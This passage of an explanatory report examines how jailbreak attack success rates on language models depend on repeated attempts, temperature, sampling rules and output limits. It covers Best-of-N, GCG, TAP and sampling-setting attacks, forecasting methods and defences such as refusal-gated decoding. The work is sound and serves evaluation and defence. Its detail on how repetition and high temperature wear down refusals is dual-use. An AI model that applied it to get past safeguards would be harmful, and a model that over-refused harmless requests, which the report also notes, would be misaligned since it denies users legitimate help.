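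Each comparison adds another set of long and expensive runs. If a team can run only one, it should probably choose the harmless version of the task, because without it a rise or fall in refusals has no clear meaning.

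## How does the number of attempts change a success rate?

A model that refuses a harmful request may answer it on a later attempt, because most services draw each answer at random. Repeated attempts therefore raise the attack success rate even when the model and the list of requests stay the same. How far the rate rises depends on how much the chance of success varies between requests, and an average success rate does not show this variation.

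### From one attempt to K attempts

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at one particular request succeeds, so the attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case, at least one succeeds:

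$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

| p | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

When p is small, 1/p attempts give a chance of about 63%, and three times as many give about 95%.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to criticise a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues. Huang's group collected 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, and counted a success if the most promising answer was harmful. With 392 attempts, even a request with p = 0.01 has a 98% chance of at least one harmful answer. The group reported a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, and 31% for GCG, an attack that adds a machine-chosen string to the request. But GCG's rate came from a single answer per request, so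 the two rates can't be used to tell which attack is better.

### Why the average p is not enough

A one-shot success rate is the average of p over all the requests on the list. Very different lists can have the same average. In each row of this table it is 0.02:

| How p varies across the requests | One-shot | Best-of-50 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for every request | 2% | 64% | over 99.9% |
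| 0.04 for half, 0 for the rest | 2% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.2 for a tenth, 0 for the rest | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 for 2% of requests, 0 for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Extra attempts don't raise the success rate on requests that have already succeeded or never will. For a given average success rate per attempt, the best-of-K rate is therefore highest when every request has the same chance of success, p. A tester who uses the average as p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K gets an upper limit, which may be far above the actual rate.

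Real lists of requests can come close to the bottom row. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded in nearly every attempt on some requests but failed in all 100 attempts on a large share of the others.

The spread of success across requests can also change while the average stays the same. In Chouldechova and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, but others that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance, which was often enough to produce a success within 49 attempts.

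In government tests of agent hijacking, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. NIST, the US standards agency, concluded that testing attacks over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, two attempts would already have given 82%, so some attacks must have been much harder than others.

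### What breaks the independence assumption

At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time, so fifty attempts provide little more information than one. Attempts at higher temperatures can also depend on a shared factor, most often the wording of the prompt.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models many randomly altered versions of each harmful request. They then resent versions that had worked once, 100 times each at temperature 1. The average share of harmful answers ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Success therefore depends partly on chance, but wording matters too, since more than half of the requests to Claude had failed in all 100 different versions.

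Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the two kinds of repetition. Suppose a tester writes N random versions of one request and collects M answers to each. If version w succeeds with probability $p_w$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - \left(\mathbb{E}_w\left[(1 - p_w)^M\right]\right)^N$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over versions. Take a request for which half of the versions have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0. Ten different versions, with one answer each, give a 65% chance of success. Ten answers to one version give only 45%, because half the time the tester has picked a version that never works. Both tests use ten attempts with an average p of 0.1. A report that says "best-of-10" should say which kind it means.

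In some attacks, a second model reads each answer and uses it to improve the next prompt, so the attempts are deliberately not independent. For these attacks, and for repeated attempts within one conversation, p changes between attempts and the simple formula does not apply. A provider may also end the series early by suspending the account after a run of suspicious requests. More attempts also make it more likely that the judge will mark at least one harmless answer as harmful.

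### How success grows over thousands of attempts

Hughes and colleagues were the first to measure this growth for jailbreaking over a wide range of attempts. They tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times, altering it at random each time and sampling at a temperature of 1. People checked every answer that the automatic judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests (one of the 159) when asked once, without alterations. The rate was 41% after 100 altered attempts and 78% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate rose from 0% to 50%.

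Much of the success came from altering the requests. After 500 attempts at GPT-4o, the success rate was 56% with altered requests, 22 times the rate from repeating the unaltered ones. The same requests also tended to be harder across models. The rank correlation between two models' orders of difficulty was typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order.

For most models, the growth followed a power law. If A is the success rate after K attempts (the paper writes N for K), then

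$$-\log A \approx a K^{-b}$$

with values of a and b that depend on the model. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final rate, the average error was 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest rates.

This result is odd, because the formula for a single request does not give a power law. The chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K, which falls exponentially and so eventually much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and found that individual requests did follow the exponential, and that the power law appears only in the average across requests.

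It comes from requests with a very small p. After K attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/K have succeeded, and nearly all those with p well below 1/K have not. The share still unbroken therefore depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. In the simplest case, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average share still unbroken is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - p)^K \, dp = \frac{1}{K + 1}$$

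The average failure rate is 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. This is a power law with an exponent of about 1, even though the failure rate for each individual request falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ and, under mild conditions, only then, where p is the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds.

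The proof also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that grew faster than a power law. Every request succeeded within the 10,000 attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the growth of the average.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Few red teams can make thousands of attempts at every request. They can instead try each request 100 times, use the share of successes as its p, and put that into the formula for a larger K, but this sets p to 0 for any request with no successes and so predicts that it will never succeed. A request with a true p of 0.005 has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

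Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a method called SABER that estimates how p varies across the whole list. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β:

$$f(p) \propto p^{\alpha - 1}(1 - p)^{\beta - 1}$$

A small α means that many requests have a p close to zero. The method chooses the α and β that best explain the number of successes for each request, so a request with no successes counts as evidence of a low p without fixing it at 0. Averaging (1 − p)^K over this distribution gives a share of unbroken requests that, for large K, shrinks in proportion to $K^{-\alpha}$. If $A_n$ is the success rate measured after n attempts, the forecast for K attempts is

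$$A_K \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 75% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, a value from one of the paper's tests. Ten times as many attempts multiply the share of requests that have not succeeded by 0.1^0.37, or about 0.43. That share falls from 25% to 10.7%, so the forecast success rate after 1,000 attempts is 89.3%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They measured the true success rates from 10,000 attempts per request, then used SABER to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts from a random 100 of them. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious shortcut. For randomly altered requests to GPT-4.1-mini, under one of the judges, the true rate was 92.6%, while SABER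 predicted 89.4% and the shortcut 77.2%. SABER's largest error was 6 points, and most of its errors were underestimates, so a developer should not treat the forecast as a worst case.

The Beta distribution fitted nine of the twelve combinations. One was borderline and two failed, mostly because too many requests had a p near 0 or 1. Under a single Beta distribution, no request has a p of exactly 0, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests can never succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* used a version of this extension on its divided data, but the fit was still poor.

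Biroli challenges the power law, having found that the exponent kept growing with the number of attempts. The tests used 400 harmful requests and mostly a different kind of random alteration, which adds noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Biroli also fitted a statistical model to results from at most 100 alterations and used it to predict the unbroken share at 10,000. On two Qwen models, these predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from SABER's distribution were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

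For a safety report, this disagreement may matter less than it seems. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts diverged only once the unbroken share fell below 0.1%, which is less than one request in 400. The disagreement matters more for robust models, where much of the list is still unbroken after 100 attempts. The number of requests also limits any such forecast, because at very large K the curve depends on the one or two hardest requests that happen to be on the list.

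### Comparing attacks with equal numbers of attempts

The ranking of two attacks can change as K grows. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random alteration had a lower success rate on the first attempt than an attack that uses a trained model to write additions to the prompt, but a higher one by the fifteenth.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared eleven attacks while giving each the same number of calls to the target model. They counted every answer from the target as one call, even when several arrived in a batch, and stopped work on a request at its first success. On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two of the attacks gave these results:

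| Attack | Success rate with 5 calls | Success rate with 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, in which a second model revises the prompts | 60.5% | 91.5% |
| Best-of-N, with random alterations | 43.5% | 96.0% |

TAP would appear to be the stronger attack in a test limited to 5 calls, but Best-of-N would appear stronger in a test limited to 100. Even with a limit of 100, TAP needed fewer calls per request on average, 16.2 against 27.4 for Best-of-N. The ranking also depends on the target model, since on GPT-4o TAP still had the higher success rate after 100 calls, 85.0% against 54.5%.

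TAP calls the second model as well as the target, so its calls to the target are only part of the total. He and colleagues count the two separately. Best-of-N doesn't use a second model. The three attacks in the study that use a fixed set of templates had five or eight each, so allowing more calls added nothing once they had tried them all.

An attack's best-of-K success rate should at least beat the rate from plain repetition. To measure that baseline, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at temperature 2.0. The best-of-50 success rate was 0.83. The requests came from an earlier study that tested 17 jailbreaking methods with about 50 attempts each. The best method scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

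The 0.83 does not mean that repetition alone defeats most refusals, because the two studies used different judges and many of the 160 requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of the policy it was supposed to break. With GPT-4o at temperature 1, repeating each HarmBench request unchanged 500 times succeeded on only about 2.5% of these more clearly harmful requests. The baseline has to come from the same requests, model, settings and judge as the attack.

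### One careless user or one persistent attacker

A one-shot rate is suitable for describing people who ask once and accept the answer. If a million people each send one request drawn at random from a list with an average p of 0.02, the model will give about 20,000 harmful answers. This is true whether every request has p = 0.02 or 2% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, because each person makes a new draw from the list. For the same reason, the chance that at least one of 50 such people gets a harmful answer is 64% in both cases.

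A persistent attacker wants the answer to one particular request and keeps trying. The best-of-K rate is the share of requests on which such an attacker would succeed within K attempts. For K = 50, it is 64% in the first case above and 2% in the second. A developer who saw only the one-shot rate could not tell the two cases apart, although the second might need only a fix for a few requests.

K should reflect how many attempts an attacker could really make, given rate limits, account suspensions and cost. The cost can be low. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run against GPT-4o that made 100 attempts per request and reached a 50% success rate. A developer can also estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given rate. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict that random alterations to requests would take 466 attempts to reach 95% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The true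 number was 484.

A best-of-K rate also assumes that the attacker can recognise the one useful answer among the failures, which is easy when the failures are refusals but harder when they are confident nonsense. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this assumption by having one classifier choose the most promising answer and a second one judge it. The success rate was only modestly lower than when the judge examined every answer. But the two classifiers had the same kind of training and probably made similar mistakes, so an attacker without expert knowledge might do worse.

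## Do temperature and other sampling settings make a model less safe?

Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more likely, and when a model normally refuses a request, an unlikely answer may be a harmful one. When testers collect one answer per request at temperatures between 0 and 1, average attack success rates often barely change. The effect is easier to see when they collect many answers per request, or raise the temperature well above 1 and use other settings to keep the text readable.

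### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Chat models tend to refuse with a few stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Refusals depend largely on these openings. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Forcing its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the figure to 2.1%. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who apologise like this rarely go on to do what they have just declined to do.

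Conversely, the chat version of the same model almost never produced a harmful answer from the beginning, but when given the first five tokens of one, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With the first 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the chat and base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training had mainly changed how answers begin. The researchers suggest that ordinary training does little to change later parts of an answer. People who write example answers don't start a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for one.

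These models are old, but newer ones also nearly always refuse at the start of a response. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding to collect 8,512 refusals from seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. Only 31 of the refusals began as if the model would comply and declined later.

The model's internal state can predict a refusal even before the model writes anything. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt. For every model, it scored at least 0.992 at predicting whether the greedy answer would be a refusal, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Sampling can still produce a different opening, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from that opening.

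### A contest between two openings

Suppose that an answer can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with an agreement to help, and that the refusal's logit is higher by 5. The softmax formula then gives the complying opening a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5/T}}$$

If each complying opening leads to a harmful answer, p is also the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the best-of-K formula gives the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts:

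| Temperature | One attempt | Best-of-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.7% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 3.4% | 83% |
| 2.0 | 7.6% | 98% |

A tester who draws one answer would probably see a refusal at every temperature in the table. With 50 answers, the tester would usually see only refusals at temperature 1 but at least one harmful answer at temperature 2.

Raising the temperature can also make a model refuse more often. If the complying opening's logit is 5 higher than the refusing opening's, the probability of the complying opening falls from 99.3% at temperature 1 to 92.4% at temperature 2. A higher temperature moves both openings' probabilities towards one half, so the model becomes less likely to refuse what it usually refuses and more likely to refuse what it usually answers.

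The example omits that real models have many ways to refuse, and that an answer that starts helpfully can still turn into a refusal or a harmless change of subject. Most importantly, it omits that the decoder uses the same temperature for every later token, so the text may become incoherent. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that testers nearly always add top-k or top-p to limit this.

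Top-p sampling may not be enough to keep answers readable at high temperatures. Howard and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with its standard top-p of 0.9, and a detector for garbled text flagged 70.5% of the answers at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2.0. When the probabilities are very flat, it takes very many tokens to make up 90% of the total, so top-p removes few of them. A judge that looks for useful harmful content would have given the model an excellent safety score at temperature 2.0 because nearly all its answers were garbled. The researchers had to switch to a stricter sampling rule before they could study the model's refusals.

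### The 2023 result and its replication

In 2023, Huang and colleagues drew attention to sampling with *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They left the harmful requests unchanged, collected 392 answers to each under 49 combinations of settings, and reported that the success rate rose from 0% to over 95%. People often cite the paper as evidence that a change of settings can undo safety training.

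But the experiment changed both the settings and the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues separated the two. They used the same 100 requests and 49 combinations of settings, but drew 49 answers under each combination to compute both a one-shot rate and a best-of-49 rate for it. They tested the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, since the original experiment had stopped at 1.0.

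On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, k and p. A second list of 160 requests gave the same pattern. If some settings made the model less safe in general, the one-shot rate should have risen under them too. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the gains came from combining very random settings with many attempts, which partly contradicts the claim that particular settings make a model more vulnerable. The 7B model is a partial exception because its one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

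It may seem odd that the average can stay flat while the best-of-49 rate climbs. An invented list of requests shows how this happens. The model firmly refuses 80% of them, with the refusing opening ahead by 8, and usually answers the other 20%, with the complying opening ahead by 3:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, firmly refused request | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| Chance of success, usually answered request | 95.3% | 81.8% |
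| One-shot rate for the whole list | 19.1% | 17.8% |
| Best-of-49 rate for the whole list | 21.3% | 67.1% |

The one-shot rate falls slightly because the losses on requests the model usually answers outweigh the gains on the others. With 49 attempts, those losses no longer matter, since a request with an 81.8% chance of succeeding each time is practically certain to succeed at least once. The small gains on the refused requests add up, and more than half of those requests now succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar shift in their data.

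This makes Huang and colleagues' comparison of their method with GCG even harder to defend. They judged their own method on the best of 392 answers and GCG on a single answer, and the most random settings raise the success rate much more when the best of 392 is counted. GCG works through 500 versions of its added string, but Huang's group tested only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 of those versions worked.

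Repetition can expose failures at an ordinary temperature too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods counted any successes. They then drew 100 answers to each request at temperature 0.8, Ollama's documented default, and a judge model counted a success for half of the requests. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases put the rate at 100%, but the answers included incoherent and unrelated text. The researchers did not repeat the experiment at other temperatures, so it provides strong evidence about repetition but little about temperature.

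### How often a verdict changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much sampling settings and chance affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. The study used 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

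| Share of requests whose label changed | Across all 20 answers | Five answers at temperature 0 | Five answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Labels changed more often at temperature 1 than at temperature 0 for every model, though some still changed at temperature 0. For Llama, a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. A tester who draws one answer per request at temperature 1 would misclassify about one request in ten.

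But many of these changes were minor. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of requests with a changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The unstable requests were also concentrated in a few areas. In a separate analysis of Llama, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyright had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The models' responses seem to vary most when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

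More variation did not mean more harm on average. The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, while the rate over all four temperatures works out at about 6%. Larsen suggests that some answers at temperature 1 may have been too incoherent to help anyone. The study used no top-k or top-p filtering, which makes this more plausible, but Larsen did not measure coherence. Without that measurement, the low rate is poor evidence that temperature 1 makes these models safer.

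The variation helps an attacker who can repeat a request. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 answers complied, and for half of those 454, an attacker would need no more than about two attempts on average. In the other 87% of combinations, none of the 20 answers complied, so an attacker would need a different method or many more attempts.

### Refusals at temperatures above 1

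High temperatures are useful to developers because they produce more varied text for tasks such as fiction and brainstorming. Newer sampling rules such as min-p keep that text readable, so incoherence no longer provides accidental protection.

Howard and colleagues studied how sampling temperature affects refusals. They gave seven models 2,650 requests, about half of which the models should answer. They first recorded which requests each model refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten answers to each request at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with a maximum length of 128 tokens. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

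At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the greedy refusals survived, meaning that the sampled answer was also a readable refusal. That sounds reassuring until one looks at ten answers together. The next table gives the share of refused requests for which at least one of the ten was a coherent non-refusal:

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
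| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

The share rises with temperature for all seven models, and for Llama it increases about fivefold. These figures are still lower than the average survival rate would suggest. If every refusal had the same 8.1% chance of failing in each answer, 57% of them would fail at least once in ten answers. Some of the failed refusals were garbled text, which the table leaves out, and the rest were concentrated in a minority of requests where the refusal failed repeatedly.

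A coherent non-refusal can be harmless, partly because some of the refused requests were themselves harmless. For example, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,107 requests under greedy decoding, 88 of which it should have answered. The published figures imply that at temperature 2.0 it dropped its refusal in more than a quarter of its answers to those 88, but in only about 7% of its answers to the harmful requests. Part of the apparent loss of safety is therefore a model refusing fewer harmless requests. A non-refusal can also be vague or wrong, and an answer that breaks off after 128 tokens may contain nothing useful.

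The judges' votes are also imperfect. Three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, and the panel agreed with their majority on 45. In all five disagreements, the panel labelled the answer a refusal and most of the researchers did not. In two of those answers, the model declined to provide information about fictional things, such as Sherlock Holmes's medical records.

A judge that only looks for standard refusal phrases could badly misjudge the effect of temperature, because models also change how they phrase refusals. On harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B had refused, 72.5% of its answers at temperature 1.0 opened with a standard refusal phrase, compared with 47.3% at temperature 2.0. Such a judge would count non-refusals as rising from 27.5% to 52.7%. According to the panel, coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the answers that didn't open with a standard phrase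 were still refusals, worded less familiarly.

### Keeping the refusal and the variety

Howard and colleagues' method, refusal-gated decoding, uses the fact that models nearly always refuse at the start. It lets a model refuse as it would at temperature 0 and answer everything else at a high temperature:

1. The software begins an answer with greedy decoding and checks the text after each token against a list of known refusal openings.
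2. If the text no longer fits any of them, the software discards it and starts again from the prompt at the high temperature.
3. If the text continues to fit, the software finishes the greedy answer and returns it.

A first token such as "I" fits because it could become "I cannot". If the next token is "think", the text no longer fits, so the software discards the greedy tokens and starts again. Answers to these requests therefore have exactly the same probabilities as under ordinary sampling.

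The method raised the average share of refusals that survived at temperature 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused requests with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. For requests that the model doesn't refuse, the check takes one to three extra tokens on average and adds 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time. Writing out a complete greedy answer first would protect refusals just as well but take almost twice as long.

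Most of the missed refusals began in an unusual way, for instance by steering the user towards another subject. A variant that uses the model's activations at the end of the prompt detects some of these and adds at most 0.5% to the response time.

The researchers also tested two separate classifiers that detect harmful prompts and send them to greedy decoding. These protected refusals about as well, but on one set of requests they also triggered greedy decoding for up to 77% of those the model would have answered, removing the variety that a high temperature was meant to provide.

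Refusal-gated decoding preserves the refusals a model gives at temperature 0, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests. It does nothing for harmful requests that the model answers at temperature 0. It also runs outside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

A change to the model itself would be harder to avoid. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then turned into a refusal, so that the model learned to refuse after a bad start. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. Then they repeated Huang and colleagues' attack, with these results:

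| Success rate of the sampling-settings attack | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' own requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In a standard comparison with an older model's answers, the share of wins fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The experiment is good evidence that shallow refusals were a large part of the problem for Llama 2, since the attack used the same range of settings before and after the change. But one in nine of the 330 instructions still produced a harmful answer, and the experiment covers only one model.

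### Why studies disagree about temperature

Several studies report that models become less safe as the temperature rises. *SafeChain* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The safety score of one, R1-7B, fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. The score counts a request as safe only if all of several answers are safe, so it behaves like a best-of-K rate. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attack success on one set of jailbreak prompts rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8, even for models with extra safety training.

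Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found no clear effect of temperature in *The Great Pretender*. When they raised the target models' temperature from 0 to 1, success rates changed by at most 18 percentage points, with no consistent direction. They conclude that testers don't need to report the temperature at this stage.

Much of this disagreement probably arises because the studies started with different kinds of prompts. Monteuuis and colleagues used prompts that an attack had already refined. Some had success rates above 90%, and a higher temperature can lower rates like these by more than it can raise them. Hughes and colleagues found a small effect of this kind when they took altered prompts that had already worked once and sent them again. On all six models, the prompts succeeded more often at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, by between 0.1 and 7.9 percentage points. At temperature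 0, each prompt tended to work either nearly every time or almost never. Howard and colleagues, by contrast, counted only requests that the model had refused, so randomness could do little except weaken the refusals.

The range of temperatures tested also matters. Larsen, Hughes and colleagues, and Monteuuis and colleagues all stopped at 1, while the largest effects in Howard and colleagues' data appear at 2. Monteuuis and colleagues also evaluated only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moved the success rate by 10 percentage points. Ten prompts and a maximum temperature of 1 are too little evidence for their advice to leave the temperature out of a report, especially when other testers may draw dozens of answers to each request.

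There is less evidence on top-p and top-k than on temperature. *SafeChain* found no significant effect of either, and the 2026 study of reasoning models found milder effects than for temperature. Small effects make sense at a temperature of 1 or below, because the tokens that these rules remove have little probability. At a temperature of 2, these rules can determine whether the model writes readable text, and so whether a tester sees harmful answers or nonsense.

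If a product has a fixed temperature, the most informative test uses that temperature and draws several answers to each request. If users can change the temperature, testers should also try values up to the highest allowed and check that the answers are still coherent. Some providers now fix the temperature at 1.0 on their newest models. An attacker can't flatten the probabilities on these models by raising the temperature, but can still send the same request repeatedly.

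## Which other settings change what a tester sees?

A request to a model usually includes settings besides temperature and the sampling rule. A tester can limit the length of the answer and adjust how much the model reasons before it replies. On some models, the tester can also fix how the answer begins or what format it takes. Any of these settings can turn a recorded refusal into a recorded success, or the reverse. Developers have withdrawn some of them from their newest hosted models.

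### Where the answer stops

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a standard test, to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They noticed that earlier studies had let models generate answers of different lengths. When the judge only searched for fixed phrases, changing the output limit alone moved the attack success rate by up to 30%. They concluded that comparisons between the earlier papers were close to meaningless, and fixed the length in their own test at 512 tokens.

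Their definition of the attack success rate includes the limit, T:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are prompts meant to produce a harmful behaviour y, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer to $x_i$, limited to T tokens, and c is the judge's verdict (1 or 0).

HarmBench uses greedy decoding, so raising the token limit T only adds text to the end of an answer. An answer with no refusal phrase in its first 50 tokens may contain one by token 200, but a longer answer never loses a phrase that has already appeared. If the judge counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, a higher limit can lower the attack success rate but not raise it. If the judge checks for harmful content, a higher limit usually raises the rate, because a longer answer has more room for that content.

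A low limit can therefore mislead both kinds of judge:

| The whole answer | What is left after the cut | Judge that searches for refusal phrases | Judge that looks for harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| a friendly opening, then a refusal | the opening | success (wrong) | failure (right) |
| a long harmless introduction, then harmful instructions | the introduction | success (right, by luck) | failure (wrong) |
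| a refusal, then harmful instructions anyway | the refusal | failure (wrong) | failure (wrong) |
| hidden reasoning, then a refusal | nothing | success (wrong) | failure (right, by luck) |

A high limit doesn't correct a poor judge's errors. Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on answers that open with a refusal and then help anyway, on random harmless paragraphs, and on harmful answers to a different request. Many previously used judges did badly.

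The 512-token standard dates from before most models reasoned at length, and it doesn't suit those that do. According to Google Cloud, Gemini 2.5 models can use up to 8,192 tokens for thinking by default, 16 times HarmBench's entire allowance. Anthropic counts thinking towards the output limit, so a script that still sets that limit at 512 tokens could collect many empty answers from a Claude model.

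Some recent studies use even shorter limits. Howard and colleagues (2026) limited answers to 128 tokens, which was enough to detect refusals because nearly all of them come in the first few words. A study of whether answers contain usable harmful material needs a much higher limit. GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude models can write up to 128,000 tokens, so for most tests a tester can set the limit high enough that hardly any answers reach it, and count those that do.

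The same token limit also allows different amounts of text on different models. By Serval's count, 512 tokens on the generation-5 Claude models hold about as much English as 320 tokens on most other models.

An answer can also break off because a safety classifier stopped it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline a request, while Claude Mythos 5 has the same capabilities without those classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) include billing rules for refusals that arrive before any output and for those that arrive partway through an answer. When a classifier cuts an answer short, a defence has worked, but the saved transcript can look the same as one where the answer just happened to reach the output limit. The tester therefore has to save the stop reason too.

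### Reasoning effort

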